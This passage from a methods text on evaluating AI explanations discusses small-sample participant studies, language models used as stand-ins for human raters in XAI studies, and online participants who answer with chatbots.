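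The researchers first tried this with online workers. In a pilot, 33 people took an average of 31.6 seconds per question with one tree, and 24 others took 30.9 seconds with another. The standard errors were 3.0 and 2.3 seconds, so they could not tell which tree was easier. They estimated that a full search with groups of this size would cost around $1,000, and larger groups would have cost more.

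They instead recruited graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning, seven for the income data and nine for the mushroom data, and had the same people test every tree. This removed most of the variation caused by differences between people. Average response times fell over the ten rounds, while accuracy stayed above 85%. The search led to trees with few branches and short paths on the mushroom data, and to trees that used few features on the income data. A researcher who had picked one of these measures in advance might have chosen the wrong trees for the other dataset.

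Practice could also have made people faster in later rounds. To check this, the researchers had one person take the same quiz ten times. That person's average time fell by only about two seconds, much less than the improvement in the experiment. However, a test on one person is weak evidence, and the differences between trees were not statistically significant. The method is sensible for finding a promising model, but a new group of participants should then compare that model with others in random order.

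### Language models in place of people

Some researchers now give the task to a language model instead of human participants. The model can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon and doesn't get tired. The results are useful for predicting human behaviour only if people would respond to the explanations as the model does.

Lukassen and colleagues, whose shuffled explanations of electricity forecasts were discussed earlier, collected 2,730 judgments from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from 2025. The models did five tasks, including estimating the size of a forecast's error and predicting how a changed input would affect the forecast. Written explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of them. In the fifth task, the researchers corrupted some inputs to make the forecasts unreliable. The models recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when given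 no explanation and 15% when given one.

The study is smaller than its 2,730 judgments suggest, because they all came from two models, which had also written the explanations. As with the three fraud analysts, more judgments from the same readers would not show whether others behave the same way. The researchers acknowledge that they need human participants to confirm the results. They suspect that fluent text would mislead people even more, but the study can't test this.

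Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, gave the language model GPT-5-mini a passage, a question and another model's answer, then had it predict how that model would answer a second question about the same passage. They compared its accuracy with and without an explanation of the first answer, using 1,204 pairs of questions and three models.

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in exactly correct predictions (range over three models) |
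|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning that led to the answer | 18 to 24 points |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 10 to 17 points |
| A reason written after the answer | 3 to 4 points |
| The same kind of evidence in more fluent prose | 2 points |
| The most influential word | −1 to 1 point |

Much of the gain from step-by-step reasoning probably came from information about the passage. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18 points. Knowledge of the subject is therefore a confound here, as it is with human participants.

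Replacing GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-R1 for one of the three models gave a similar ranking. Hong and Roth also trained a small model to imitate the answers and checked whether explanations improved its training. The results of the two methods agreed best for step-by-step reasoning, but were weakly or even negatively correlated for explanations based on influential sentences and words. The choice of artificial participant can therefore change which explanation looks best. Written reasons produced a gain similar to the 2-point rise in accuracy from explanations in the researchers' earlier experiment with 28 people. That experiment used different questions and explained a different model, so the similarity doesn't validate the method. They call the match between artificial participants and human thinking an open question.

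*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model's ratings of explanations directly with people's. GPT-5.4 rated explanations from five methods on eight qualities, such as clarity and faithfulness, and produced 138,016 ratings. The researchers then paid 48 people £6.50 each to rate six explanations of a prediction about whether a customer would leave a phone company. For the four text-only explanations, they compared people's average ratings with GPT-5.4's.

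Over the 32 combinations of explanation and quality, the model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.69, but some of this agreement may have come from differences between the qualities. If people and the model both tend to give higher scores for clarity than for usefulness in deciding what to do, their ratings will correlate even if they rank the explanations differently. A researcher choosing between explanations needs agreement within each quality, where the correlations ranged from 1.00 for simplicity and transparency to −0.89 for usefulness in deciding what to do.

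With only four explanations, none of these separate correlations is reliable, since two random rankings of four items agree perfectly one time in 24. The model also tended to give slightly higher ratings than people did, and its average error was 0.87 points on a seven-point scale.

The researchers had also told GPT-5.4 to answer as a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user, and its ratings for clarity and simplicity were lowest when it answered as an end user. They averaged its ratings across these roles before comparing them with people's ratings, so they did not test whether real managers or end users would give similar ratings. Even agreement on ratings would not show that the model can predict which explanation improves people's decisions.

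Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend using such ratings to narrow down a large set of explanations before people evaluate the most promising ones. This is reasonable, but a model whose ratings differ from people's could discard the best explanation at the first stage. Including a few of the rejected explanations in the human study would show how often this happens. They paid their human participants only £312 in total, so leaving people out of a small comparison of ratings may save little.

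Language models are also useful for tasks that don't depend on resembling people, such as checking explanations for leakage before any participant sees them. Bona and colleagues, cited by Lukassen and colleagues, found that models match human judgments on broad qualities but are less reliable at checking numbers. Researchers should therefore be especially cautious about using a model in place of an accountant, or of a doctor reading test results.

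### When participants answer with AI

An online participant can paste a question into a chatbot and submit its answer, which gives the researcher a simulated participant without their knowledge. Response time and accuracy may not reveal this, because the chatbot's answers may be both fast and correct. They could also pass the attention checks that catch people who click at random.

If these participants ignore the explanation, they make its effect look smaller. Suppose one person in five does this in every condition and the explanation helps everyone else by 2 points. The average benefit is then only 1.6 points, and the formula gives 221 people per condition instead of 142. If people use a chatbot more often when they have no explanation, the group without explanations may also score higher than it would have without the chatbot, which hides some of the explanation's benefit.

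A researcher can ask participants not to use AI, tell them that admitting it afterwards won't affect their pay, and record when they leave the page or paste in text. These measures can fail, since someone can read a question aloud to a phone. A stronger check is to run part of the experiment in a supervised room and compare the results with the online sample's. This costs more per person, but the supervised group can be fairly small if the researcher only wants to detect widespread chatbot use, which would change the scores far more than most explanations do.
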